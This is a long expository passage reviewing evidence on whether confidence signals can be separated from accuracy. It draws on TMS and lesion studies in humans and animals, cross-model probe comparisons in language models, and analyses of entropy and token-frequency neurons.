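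In a second experiment, 27 people received prefrontal stimulation, and 17 of them had usable data. Seven of the 17 changed by at least 0.4, the change Rounis and colleagues had reported, but three got worse and four got better. Six of these seven also changed markedly after stimulation at the control site. So a change of 0.4 in one person is well within the ordinary variation between blocks.

When Bor and colleagues put the people with extreme rates back into the analysis of the first experiment, the prefrontal group did significantly worse than the controls (one-sided p = 0.037). They saw this as an example of how unreliable data can produce a spurious effect. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, considered it a successful replication. Maniscalco was also an author of the 2010 study.

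Ruby and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which stimulation really impaired metacognition and 1,000 in which it did not. Excluding people by Bor's rules left the false-positive rate at about 5% and raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 30% to 41%. A significant result that disappeared after exclusions occurred in 8.9% of the experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. Someone who began with even odds should then believe in the effect with a probability of

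$$\frac{0.089}{0.089 + 0.029} \approx 0.75$$

This calculation has a weakness, because the real experiment did not produce the pattern whose frequency Ruby and colleagues had counted. Their simulations counted a result as significant only if it passed a two-sided test, and Bor's one-sided p-value of 0.037 becomes 0.074 in a two-sided test.

The result also depended on how the researchers estimated meta-d′. Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Ruby et al*, tried two other standard methods on the same data. The p-values for the difference between the prefrontal and control groups were:

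| Method of estimating meta-d′ | Everyone included | After exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, as in the 2010 study (one-sided) | 0.037 | 0.41 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Bayesian | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Only one of the six analyses finds an effect, and the original finding is also weak evidence for one. Bor's rules would exclude the 13 least reliable of the 20 people in the 2010 study, and Ruby and colleagues confirm that the effect is not significant in the other seven. Seven people are too few to rule out an effect, but the original result depends on data from the 13 who would be excluded. Ruby and colleagues also estimate that a study of the original size would detect an effect as large as the reported one only 31% of the time.

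*DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (Martin, Lane and Hsu, 2023) reports a later test, by a third group, of whether prefrontal stimulation impairs metacognition. The group registered its exclusion rules in advance and used brain scans to position the coil. Of the 33 people who completed the experiment, 21 met the criteria. On the original task, the data were eight times more probable if the stimulation did not impair metacognition than if it did.

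Martin and colleagues also added a version in which the square and diamond were illusions created by notched discs. Prefrontal stimulation lowered metacognitive efficiency in this version, but only after they removed one outlying participant, and the data were only about twice as probable with an effect as without one. They think it more plausible that this kind of stimulation does not disrupt metacognition.

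Other stimulation studies don't settle the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* reports a prefrontal effect on judgements about faces, using six fixed contrasts instead of a staircase so that accuracy can be compared directly at each contrast. In *Distinguishing the roles of dorsolateral and anterior PFC in visual metacognition*, Shekhar applied pulses while people were forming their confidence. According to Martin and colleagues, dorsolateral pulses changed how confident people were overall, while anterior pulses made their confidence more informative. Fleming's patients, who had damage to the anterior region, showed the opposite effect, so pulses meant to disrupt a region may not be equivalent to losing it.

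### How long a rat will wait

Animals can't rate their confidence, so experimenters have to infer it from behaviour. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) measured how long rats would wait for a reward. Each rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went to the left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. If the choice was correct, water arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it was wrong, nothing happened, and the rat eventually left to start another trial. The experimenters also withheld the water on 10% to 15% of correct trials to see how long a rat would wait when it was right.

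A rat that wants as much water as possible should wait longer when it is more likely to be right. If $C$ is the probability that the choice was correct, $\tau$ is the time constant of the delays and $\kappa$ is the rate at which the rat could earn rewards elsewhere, the best waiting time is

$$t = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

In the experiment, $\tau$ was 1.5 seconds. If the rat could earn one reward every 15 seconds by moving on, it should wait 6.6 seconds when it is 90% confident and 3.9 seconds when 60% confident. The rats' behaviour fitted this model well. They waited longer after correct choices than after mistakes, even when the mixture was the same.

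Lak and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, by injecting the drug muscimol. On other days the same rats received salt water or no injection. The drug did not significantly change accuracy or average waiting time. But it made the rats wait less after correct choices and longer after mistakes, so their waiting times predicted less reliably whether they were right.

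The experimenters used fixed mixtures in random order instead of a staircase, and calculated a version of AUROC separately for each mixture. This is a stronger control because a change in the balance of easy and hard trials cannot lower a score that covers only one level of difficulty.

The main analysis used only four of the nine implanted rats. Lak and colleagues excluded the other five because the tubes carrying the drug had missed their target. In two of these rats, the tubes had also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and the drug lowered accuracy. In the other three, the tubes were too far to one side, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. These exclusions were based on anatomy instead of test scores, so they are less worrying than those in the stimulation dispute, but four rats is still a small sample for concluding that accuracy was unaffected.

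The drug did not shorten all the waits, as a general loss of motivation would have. It is harder to tell whether the rats lost information about whether their choices were correct or the ability to use it. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together in perceptual areas, then passes confidence on to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, the drug left the information intact but stopped it from guiding how long the rats waited.

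Later work is consistent with a broad role for the orbitofrontal cortex. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, recorded neurons there whose activity reflected confidence across different senses and kinds of behaviour. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, trained mice to respond to sounds that predicted reward more reliably in some blocks of trials than in others. The mice waited longer when the sounds were less reliable, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment. The mice were tracking the reliability of a cue rather than the correctness of a choice they had already made. The region may therefore help animals adjust their timing to uncertainty in general, which makes it a poor candidate for a dedicated self-knowledge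 mechanism.

### Monkeys that opt out or place bets

*Cerebral hierarchies* describes a 2013 study of confidence by Komura and colleagues, in which monkeys could skip a difficult visual judgement in return for a smaller, certain reward. About 30% of neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain that is connected to the visual cortex, fired more when the monkeys behaved as if they were certain. Weaker firing predicted that a monkey would opt out, even when the stimulus was equally clear. Silencing the pulvinar with muscimol made the monkeys opt out more often but did not make their judgements less accurate.

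Comparing equally clear stimuli controls for difficulty in the recordings, but it doesn't explain why the drug made the monkeys opt out more often. Lak and colleagues point out that the monkeys might have become less attentive or less willing to take risks. More frequent opting out is also a change in overall confidence, or in how confident a monkey must be before it takes the test. It doesn't show that the monkeys became worse at telling which judgements they would get right.

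A bias in where the animal looks is another possible explanation. In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, researchers silenced the upper part of the pulvinar on one side in two monkeys, which reported the colour of a target by looking at it. The monkeys became less likely to choose targets on the side of the visual field opposite the inactivation, but their d′ was largely unchanged. Such a bias could also affect how often a monkey looks at the opt-out target.

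Experimenters can improve the opt-out task by offering the certain reward on only some trials. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* used this design with two monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots, offering the certain reward on a random half of the trials. The monkeys were more accurate when they turned the reward down than when it wasn't offered, so they were using information about the particular trial. Suppressing neurons in MT, an area that processes motion, biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence, as a first-order account would predict. The effect soon faded, which suggests the brain can quickly compensate for a disturbance.

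Bets placed after each decision avoid the main problem with opting out, because every trial provides both an answer and a measure of confidence. Miyamoto and colleagues (2017) used such bets with monkeys and found that inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex impaired the monkeys' judgements about their own memory. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) summarises this line of work as showing that dorsal prefrontal areas matter for confidence about objects a monkey has seen before, and anterior areas for awareness that an object is new.

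This also separates one kind of confidence from another, and it has the same advantage as Fleming's comparison. A monkey that no longer understood the bets, or no longer cared about winning them, should bet badly on both familiar and new objects. But recognising an old object may be easier or harder than rejecting a new one, so accuracy still needs to be matched between the two.

In their own lesion study, Kwok and colleagues found that monkeys' judgements about their memory depended on the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but not on the orbitofrontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex therefore serves confidence about memory as well as perception, although the results from Fleming's patients might have suggested that it serves only confidence about perception. The orbitofrontal cortex does not seem necessary for every kind of confidence, although it was necessary for the confidence that rats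 showed in their waiting times.

### Blindsight and the cautious observer

Blindsight is the best-known case in which people perform well without knowing it. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people saying they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess about objects there, some do much better than chance. One interpretation is that the damage spared a visual pathway that can guide a guess but does not produce awareness.

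The rival explanation of blindsight requires only one weak visual signal and a strict standard for saying "I saw it". Suppose the signal averages 0 when there is no light and 1 when there is, with a standard deviation of 1. A person who reports a light only when the signal exceeds 3 will report 2% of the lights. But if a light appears in one of two intervals and the person picks the interval with the stronger signal, they will be right 76% of the time. Ko and Lau proposed a signal detection explanation of blindsight in 2012.

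The dispute has the same form as the one over the ablation result. A person who calls nearly every answer a guess is like a model that reports "100" for nearly every answer. In both cases the ratings hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, but the underlying signal still might. Researchers can get around the person's strict standard by asking which of two answers they feel surer about. If the surer answer is more often correct, the person has kept some information about correctness that the ordinary ratings did not show.

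Healthy people can show a milder version of the effect. Lau and Passingham found in 2006 that changing the timing of a mask could change how often people reported seeing a shape without changing their accuracy. Ruby and colleagues mention a later replication that found this difference in visibility ratings but not in confidence ratings. Reporting that you didn't see something clearly is different from reporting that you are probably wrong, and a lesion or an ablation may affect one report without affecting the other.

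Ablation studies can use two of these controls directly: a second task with the same form of confidence report, and exclusion rules chosen before the results are known.

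## Comparing models without intervention: self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones without containing any information specific to that model. Obscure questions are hard for nearly every language model, so a model that is less confident about obscure topics will usually be less confident when it is wrong. This problem is separate from the worry that judging an answer is more easily disrupted than producing one.

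Suppose a model has a feature that activates strongly on questions about obscure topics, and half the questions in a test are obscure. The model gets 95% of the familiar questions and 45% of the obscure ones right, and it reports 95% confidence when the feature is weak and 45% when it is strong. Its accuracy is 70%, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.80. A researcher then sets the feature to zero, and the model reports 95% confidence on every question. Calibration error rises to 0.25 and AUROC falls to 0.5, while accuracy stays at 70%.

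The feature describes the questions rather than the model, even though the dissociation looks excellent. If a second model gets 90% of the familiar questions and 50% of the obscure ones right, the first model's feature also predicts the second model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.74. The feature still carries information about whether its own model is right, so it counts as self-knowledge in the broad sense used so far. But people who talk about a mechanism for knowing what one knows usually mean something narrower, which an outsider couldn't get from the question alone.

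### Confidence that twenty models share

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for this narrower kind of self-knowledge in what models say about themselves. They asked 20 models to say, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six standard test sets. They removed the passages from one set, the reading test SQuAD, so that the models had to rely on memory.

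On SQuAD, a single difficulty scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The order of questions from easier to harder was largely the same across models, which differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they output "no".

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If confidence is specific to a model, then when one model says yes and another says no, the first should be more likely to get the question right. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no relation and 1 if it is perfect. The correlation averaged only 0.037 on SQuAD and vanished among models with similar accuracy. Matching accuracy matters because a strong, confident model paired with a weak, cautious one would produce a positive correlation even if neither could tell which questions it knew.

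Mathematics seemed to be an exception, with an average correlation of 0.072 that remained after the matching. But the effect was concentrated in pairs where only one model had been trained to reason step by step. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it. Finding out this way doesn't require any mechanism for self-assessment beyond the ability to solve the problem.

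Other models' replies could even be more useful than a model's own for predicting whether it would answer correctly. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku about each SQuAD question 20 times, and its share of yes replies predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.62. The average reply of all the models did so with an AUROC of 0.75. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.73 for its own replies and 0.75 for the average.

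These results concern yes-or-no statements, a crude measure of confidence. Ghosh and colleagues had found almost no correlation between verbalised confidence and their probes' outputs, so a model's activations might contain information about its own knowledge that its statements do not.

### Predicting one model's errors from another's activations

Probes can test whether a model's activations carry self-knowledge or only reflect question difficulty. A researcher trains one probe on the model's own activations and another on a different model's activations, both to predict the first model's errors. If the first model's activations contain information about its errors that the other model's activations lack, the first probe should do better.

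*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) ran an early version of this test by training classifiers from two models to predict which questions each model could answer. The results showed some sign that a model's own classifier predicted it better, but only for one of the two models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage. It trained one language model to predict whether many models' answers were correct, and this model predicted other models' correctness at least as well as its own.

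Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. The models they compared were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose that Llama's activations show whether Llama has recalled an answer. Llama and Gemma usually succeed on the same questions, so a probe on Llama's activations can also predict Gemma's success well, without any access to Gemma.

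So they looked at the questions on which the two models disagreed. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the same questions to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and mark each model's answers.
2. Record each model's activations at the last token of the question, before it starts to answer.
3. Train probes on all the training questions to predict one model's correctness, either from its own activations or from another model's.
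4. Test the probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong.

They did not train on the disagreements alone, because in those cases one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. A probe on Llama could then predict Gemma's correctness by detecting whether Llama was right and reversing the result.

On the full set of questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On the disagreements, they gave a significant advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but none in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues then added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and repeated the analysis. The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

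| Model whose errors the probes predict | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

The advantage is consistent but very small. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a percentage of the other probe's distance from a perfect score, which makes it possible to calculate the absolute scores. For Gemma on TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe scores about 0.75 and the other probe about 0.73 on the full set, but they score about 0.53 and 0.50 on the disagreements. Even at the best layer, Gemma's own probe reaches only about 0.56 on the disagreements. Most of the information a probe can read about correctness is therefore shared between models, and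 the rest only weakly predicts which model is right when they disagree.

The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret, because the test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. During training, Llama's signal of its own recall helps predict Gemma's success, so the probe learns to rely on it. On the disagreements, Gemma is wrong whenever Llama is right, so the same signal predicts the wrong outcome. Some of the gap could therefore come from Llama's signal misleading its probe rather than from anything in Gemma's activations. Either way, some model-specific information must exist, because the signal could not mislead the probe without it.

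The gap was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from around layers 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it reflects fact retrieval. In another check, Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on the resulting activations kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. A feature that tracks how obscure a topic is would produce roughly this result, though models may also differ in how familiar they are with a name.

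The result for mathematics is limited because the probes read the activations before the model had written any of its solution. A model may have no special information about whether it will solve a problem when it has only read it, but acquire some while working on it. MATH supplied enough data, with more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of the three smaller models, but the other mathematics dataset supplied only 142 to 216.

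### What a model-specific signal might be

A signal can be specific to a model without being an assessment of the model's answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) found that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. When a false answer came from a misleading association in memory, the activations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, but false answers with no basis in memory were easy to distinguish from correct ones. So the advantage in *Masked by Consensus* could come from the recall process that produces the answer, without the model evaluating that answer further.

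Training experiments suggest another candidate. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, a probe attached to each model reached 0.73 on topics it had not been trained on.

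They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model puts all its probability on one of them, even if that option is wrong.

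For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. In general, confidence followed accuracy more closely near the training data and consistency more closely further away. Yax and colleagues call confidence that follows accuracy third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn a model's record on a topic in the same way. They call confidence that follows consistency first-person, because it comes from the model's own state.

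The first-person kind of confidence is the one that would pass a comparison between models, but a first-order account also predicts it. The probabilities that select a model's answer also determine how consistent its answers are, so confidence based on consistency needs no separate signal. A model that consistently gives the same false answer will be confident and wrong, and Yax and colleagues found many such cases.

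This evidence applies only partly to ordinary models. The training changed the networks so much that they could no longer answer the questions, so the evidence shows what a network can learn to report, not what it normally uses without that training.

### Equal accuracy and different confidence

Other researchers have compared confidence across conditions or tasks, and some of the differences look like dissociations. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared models limited in different ways, including by smaller size, degraded memory, shortened reasoning and lower numerical precision. It also tested models that answered from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often had very different calibration. Those with partial or outdated memories were much more overconfident than those with no relevant knowledge or those reasoning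 from evidence.

This refutes the idea that accuracy alone determines calibration, but a single signal could produce the whole pattern. A model with an outdated memory of who runs a country will give the old name a high score, so confidence read from that score will also be high. A model with no memory of the leader will spread its probability over many names and be less confident. The two models can be equally accurate but differ in confidence, even if neither has a separate mechanism for confidence.

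Such comparisons also depend on the choice of score. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 questions at two levels of numerical precision. The M-ratios for four subject areas had a rank correlation of zero between the two versions, while the pattern of AUROC scores was stable. A researcher using only the M-ratio might conclude that lower precision had rearranged the model's self-knowledge across subjects. With only four subject areas, though, the rank correlation is too imprecise to support a strong conclusion.

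Differences between one model's scores on two tasks can also look like a dissociation. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 on 24 questions and from 0 to 100 on 12 others. It scored 88 out of 100 on the first task, the best of eight models, and 41 on the second, the worst. On the second task, it reported a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other, although the scorer marked four of the twelve wrong.

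The second task's score includes deductions for using too little of the scale. Without them, Gemini still scored 28 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of formula doesn't explain the low score either, because the first task's formula would give Gemini about 39 on the second. But the tasks used different questions and different scales, and at least one of the four answers marked wrong was correct and was rejected only because it included a middle initial. Oliveira calls the test exploratory. At most, it shows that Gemini's reports can stop being useful when the task changes, and the ceiling on the scale could explain that even if the underlying signal were intact.

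### Choices in place of reports

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided confidence reports by borrowing a method from animal research. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The model first sees how the teammate did on 50 earlier questions. If it has information about its own knowledge, it should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

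Ackerman tested whether 17 models chose to answer the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for signs of difficulty such as topic, length and, on one dataset, human difficulty ratings. For some models, it also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between correctness and the choice to answer was at most 0.3. The maximum rose to nearly 0.5 when the analysis replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities.

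So some models' choices reflect information beyond those signs of difficulty. But most of the controls describe the question or its difficulty for people, and language models may share weaknesses that people don't have. Other models' results on the same questions would be a stronger control. The correlation with entropy also fits a first-order account, because entropy is calculated from the same probabilities that the answer is chosen from.

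Visible signs of difficulty often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own record did. These signs sometimes misled the models, and several delegated questions with numerical answers more often even though they had done better than average on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team was ever more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 points on one dataset and 8.6 on another.

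In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the earlier one. To succeed, it has to predict what it would have said. Because answers also change by chance, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model is told only that its response was lost. The best models changed their answers about half as much as perfect self-prediction would require. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both datasets that alternative strategies, such as choosing an implausible option, could not explain.

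Different models did well in the two games, and Ackerman concludes that judging confidence and predicting one's own answer are separate skills. This may be right, but a pattern across models is weak evidence about the mechanisms inside any one of them. OpenAI's models tended to answer for themselves even when the teammate was better, which would hide their self-knowledge in the first game but not in the second. Newer models did better at both games, but this doesn't show that the two abilities share a mechanism, since unrelated abilities can improve together when newer models are better at most things.

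### Checking a feature against other models' errors

Researchers can also use the comparison between models in an ablation study. Before calling a feature part of a self-knowledge mechanism, they should measure how well its strength predicts the errors of its own model and of several other models on the same questions. The other models should have similar accuracy and come from different developers. If the feature predicts their errors equally well, it probably tracks question difficulty.

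Even if a feature predicts its own model's errors better than another model's, it may still be tracking question difficulty. The obscure-topic feature had an AUROC of 0.80 for its own model and 0.74 for the other, only because obscurity affected the first model's accuracy more. A stricter test uses the same model's errors as the target throughout. The researcher trains a probe to predict those errors from other models' activations and results, then checks on new questions whether adding the feature improves the prediction.

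Measuring the effect of the ablation also requires controlling for question difficulty. The researcher can group the questions by how many other models answer them correctly, then compare AUROC within each group before and after the ablation. If the feature only tracks difficulty shared across models, removing it should lower AUROC only slightly within each group.

Questions that few models can answer are especially useful for separating self-knowledge from question difficulty. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) mapped what models know in Arabic and English. Across 18 comparisons between models from different families, 76% to 99% of what one model didn't know was also unknown to the other. Much of this overlap was inevitable because the models failed on 67% to 93% of the questions, but the facts they did know overlapped far less between models than between repeated tests of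 the same model. When a model knows a rare fact that other models don't, a feature that detects obscure topics would lower its confidence, whereas a signal of its own recall should raise it.

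## Ablating single neurons and features in language models

The entropy neurons mentioned earlier are the closest real counterpart to the feature in the hypothetical ablation result. They are named after the quantity they affect most, entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so low entropy means high confidence.

### How researchers found entropy neurons

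Two earlier groups had noticed these neurons in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the neurons work.

An active neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. For an entropy neuron this vector is unusually long. Training penalises large weights, so a long vector probably survives only if it is useful. Yet this one hardly favours any token over another. Stolfo and colleagues measured this with

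$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(\mathbf{w}) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{W}_U\|\,\|\mathbf{w}\|}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's vector and $\mathbf{W}_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. After the division by the lengths of the rows and of $\mathbf{w}$, each entry is the neuron's push on one token's logit. A neuron that raised "Canberra" and lowered "Sydney" would have a high variance. A variance near zero means that the neuron pushes every logit by about the same amount, and softmax cancels a push that all the logits share.

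The matrix itself is part of the explanation. In GPT-2 Small the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which sorts perpendicular directions by how much a matrix scales them, and found that the scaling drops almost to zero around the 755th direction. The remaining dozen or so directions have almost no effect on the logits. They call these an effective null space, and the entropy neurons' vectors lie almost entirely within it.

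### How added length makes the logits smaller

Before the network multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, it applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This gives every vector about the same length. If a neuron has added length in a direction that doesn't affect the logits, LayerNorm shrinks the rest of the vector.

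Suppose the part of the vector that determines the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length is 5, so normalisation shrinks every logit to 60% of what it would have been without the neuron. In the earlier example, the logits for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" fall from 5, 4 and 1 to 3, 2.4 and 0.6. Canberra still comes first, but its probability drops from 0.72 to 0.61.

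Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by mean-ablating neurons, with LayerNorm either running as usual or held fixed. Mean ablation changes the final vector from $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}^{-i} = \mathbf{x} + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

where $n_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar n_i$ is its average. The total effect and the direct effect are then

$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}^{-i})\bigr| \qquad \mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}}(\mathbf{x}^{-i})\bigr|$$

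The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}}$, LayerNorm divides by the same number as before the ablation, so the neuron can't affect the loss by changing the vector's length. The share of a neuron's effect that depends on LayerNorm is $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly, but for six entropy neurons the total effect was much larger than the direct effect. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. More than half of the effect in Pythia and Gemma therefore does not depend on LayerNorm, and this part may change the order in which the model ranks tokens.

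Stolfo and colleagues also ablated the last-layer neurons of LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens of text, and compared the change in entropy with how often the model's top token changed. Ablating the entropy neurons changed entropy a lot but very rarely changed the top token, which is good evidence that a separate part of the model adjusts entropy.

### Whether entropy neurons carry information about errors

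An entropy neuron could set the scale of the logits without any information about whether the top token is right. However, Stolfo and colleagues describe the strongest one in GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378, as a hedge against mistakes. Its activity slightly increases the loss when the model is right and greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

But anything that flattens the probabilities has this effect. If flattening lowers a top token's probability from 0.90 to 0.82, the loss when that token is correct rises from 0.11 to 0.20. If it also raises an unlikely token's probability from 0.01 to 0.03, the loss when that token is correct falls from 4.6 to 3.5. Using one fixed temperature above 1 for every question would produce the same pattern.

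The activity of neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small does vary with the text. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. In the second copy, the model can predict the next token from the first copy, so its loss and entropy fall sharply, and the neuron becomes more active. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%.

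So this neuron is more active where the model is more often right, the reverse of what an error detector would do. It makes more sense as a correction for excessive confidence in repeated text. Its input also comes partly from components that produce the answer, namely induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier copy of a token and promote whatever followed it. Disabling one of these heads reduced the neuron's activity considerably, and disabling two more brought it close to its level in the first copy of the text. That connection fits a first-order account at least as well as a second-order one.

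Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy and loss on ordinary text, not accuracy, calibration error or AUROC on questions. They acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence. A direct test of separate signals would check whether, among predictions to which the model gives the same probability, the neuron is more active on the wrong ones.

### What happens without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing a vector's length before LayerNorm, they should stop working in a network that no longer normalises. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such networks from GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a fixed average, one block at a time, and trained the network briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. They gave a comparison network the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

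In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the network without LayerNorm, ablating the same three neurons changed neither. The effects in the comparison network fell in between, so extra training had weakened the neurons a little but not disabled them.

This is a stronger test than ablation alone because it cuts the proposed pathway and leaves the neurons in place. It also shows that a component's weights can be misleading about its function. Without LayerNorm, the three neurons still had long vectors and low logit variance, so a researcher who looked only at the weights would have identified them as entropy neurons.

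The contrast between 3% and 0.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Training adjusts a network to minimise loss, so the scale of its logits is usually close to optimal. Near the optimum, a small change in scale has almost no effect on the loss but still changes the entropy. A nearly unchanged loss therefore doesn't show that an ablation left the answers unchanged, and the number of top tokens that changed is better evidence.

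Mean ablation lowers entropy even though it preserves the neuron's average activation, because a vector's length depends on the squares of its components. If an activation is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, its average square is 8, but holding it at its average of 2 gives a square of 4. Mean ablation therefore shortens the final vector on average, which makes the model more confident overall.

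Baroni and colleagues ablated each of the three neurons alone, and each ablation raised the loss slightly. The increase could mean that the neuron's varying activity had helped the network lower its confidence at the right times, or just that the ablation had left the logits too large on average. Fitting a new temperature to the ablated network would help separate these explanations. If some of the extra loss remained, the neuron's variation probably carried useful information about how predictable the text was.

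Removing LayerNorm altogether made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. This isn't a clean dissociation either, because the modified model's loss on held-out text was about 4% higher than the original's. Entropy neurons also account for only part of the change. In the comparison version of GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three lowered entropy to the level of the network without LayerNorm, but a loss gap of about 2% remained. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, ablating the top three moved confidence in the opposite direction, so the effect of such neurons can differ even between closely related models.

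### Token-frequency neurons

When the context gives a model no information about the next token, its best prediction is the overall frequency distribution of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from that distribution, and called them token-frequency neurons. They used Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so they could count every token.

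Their test resembles the one for entropy neurons. They ablated a neuron and measured the change in loss, then repeated the measurement while holding fixed the part of the logits proportional to the logarithm of token frequency. For a few neurons, holding this part fixed considerably reduced the effect of ablation. One of them, neuron 23.417, lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies.

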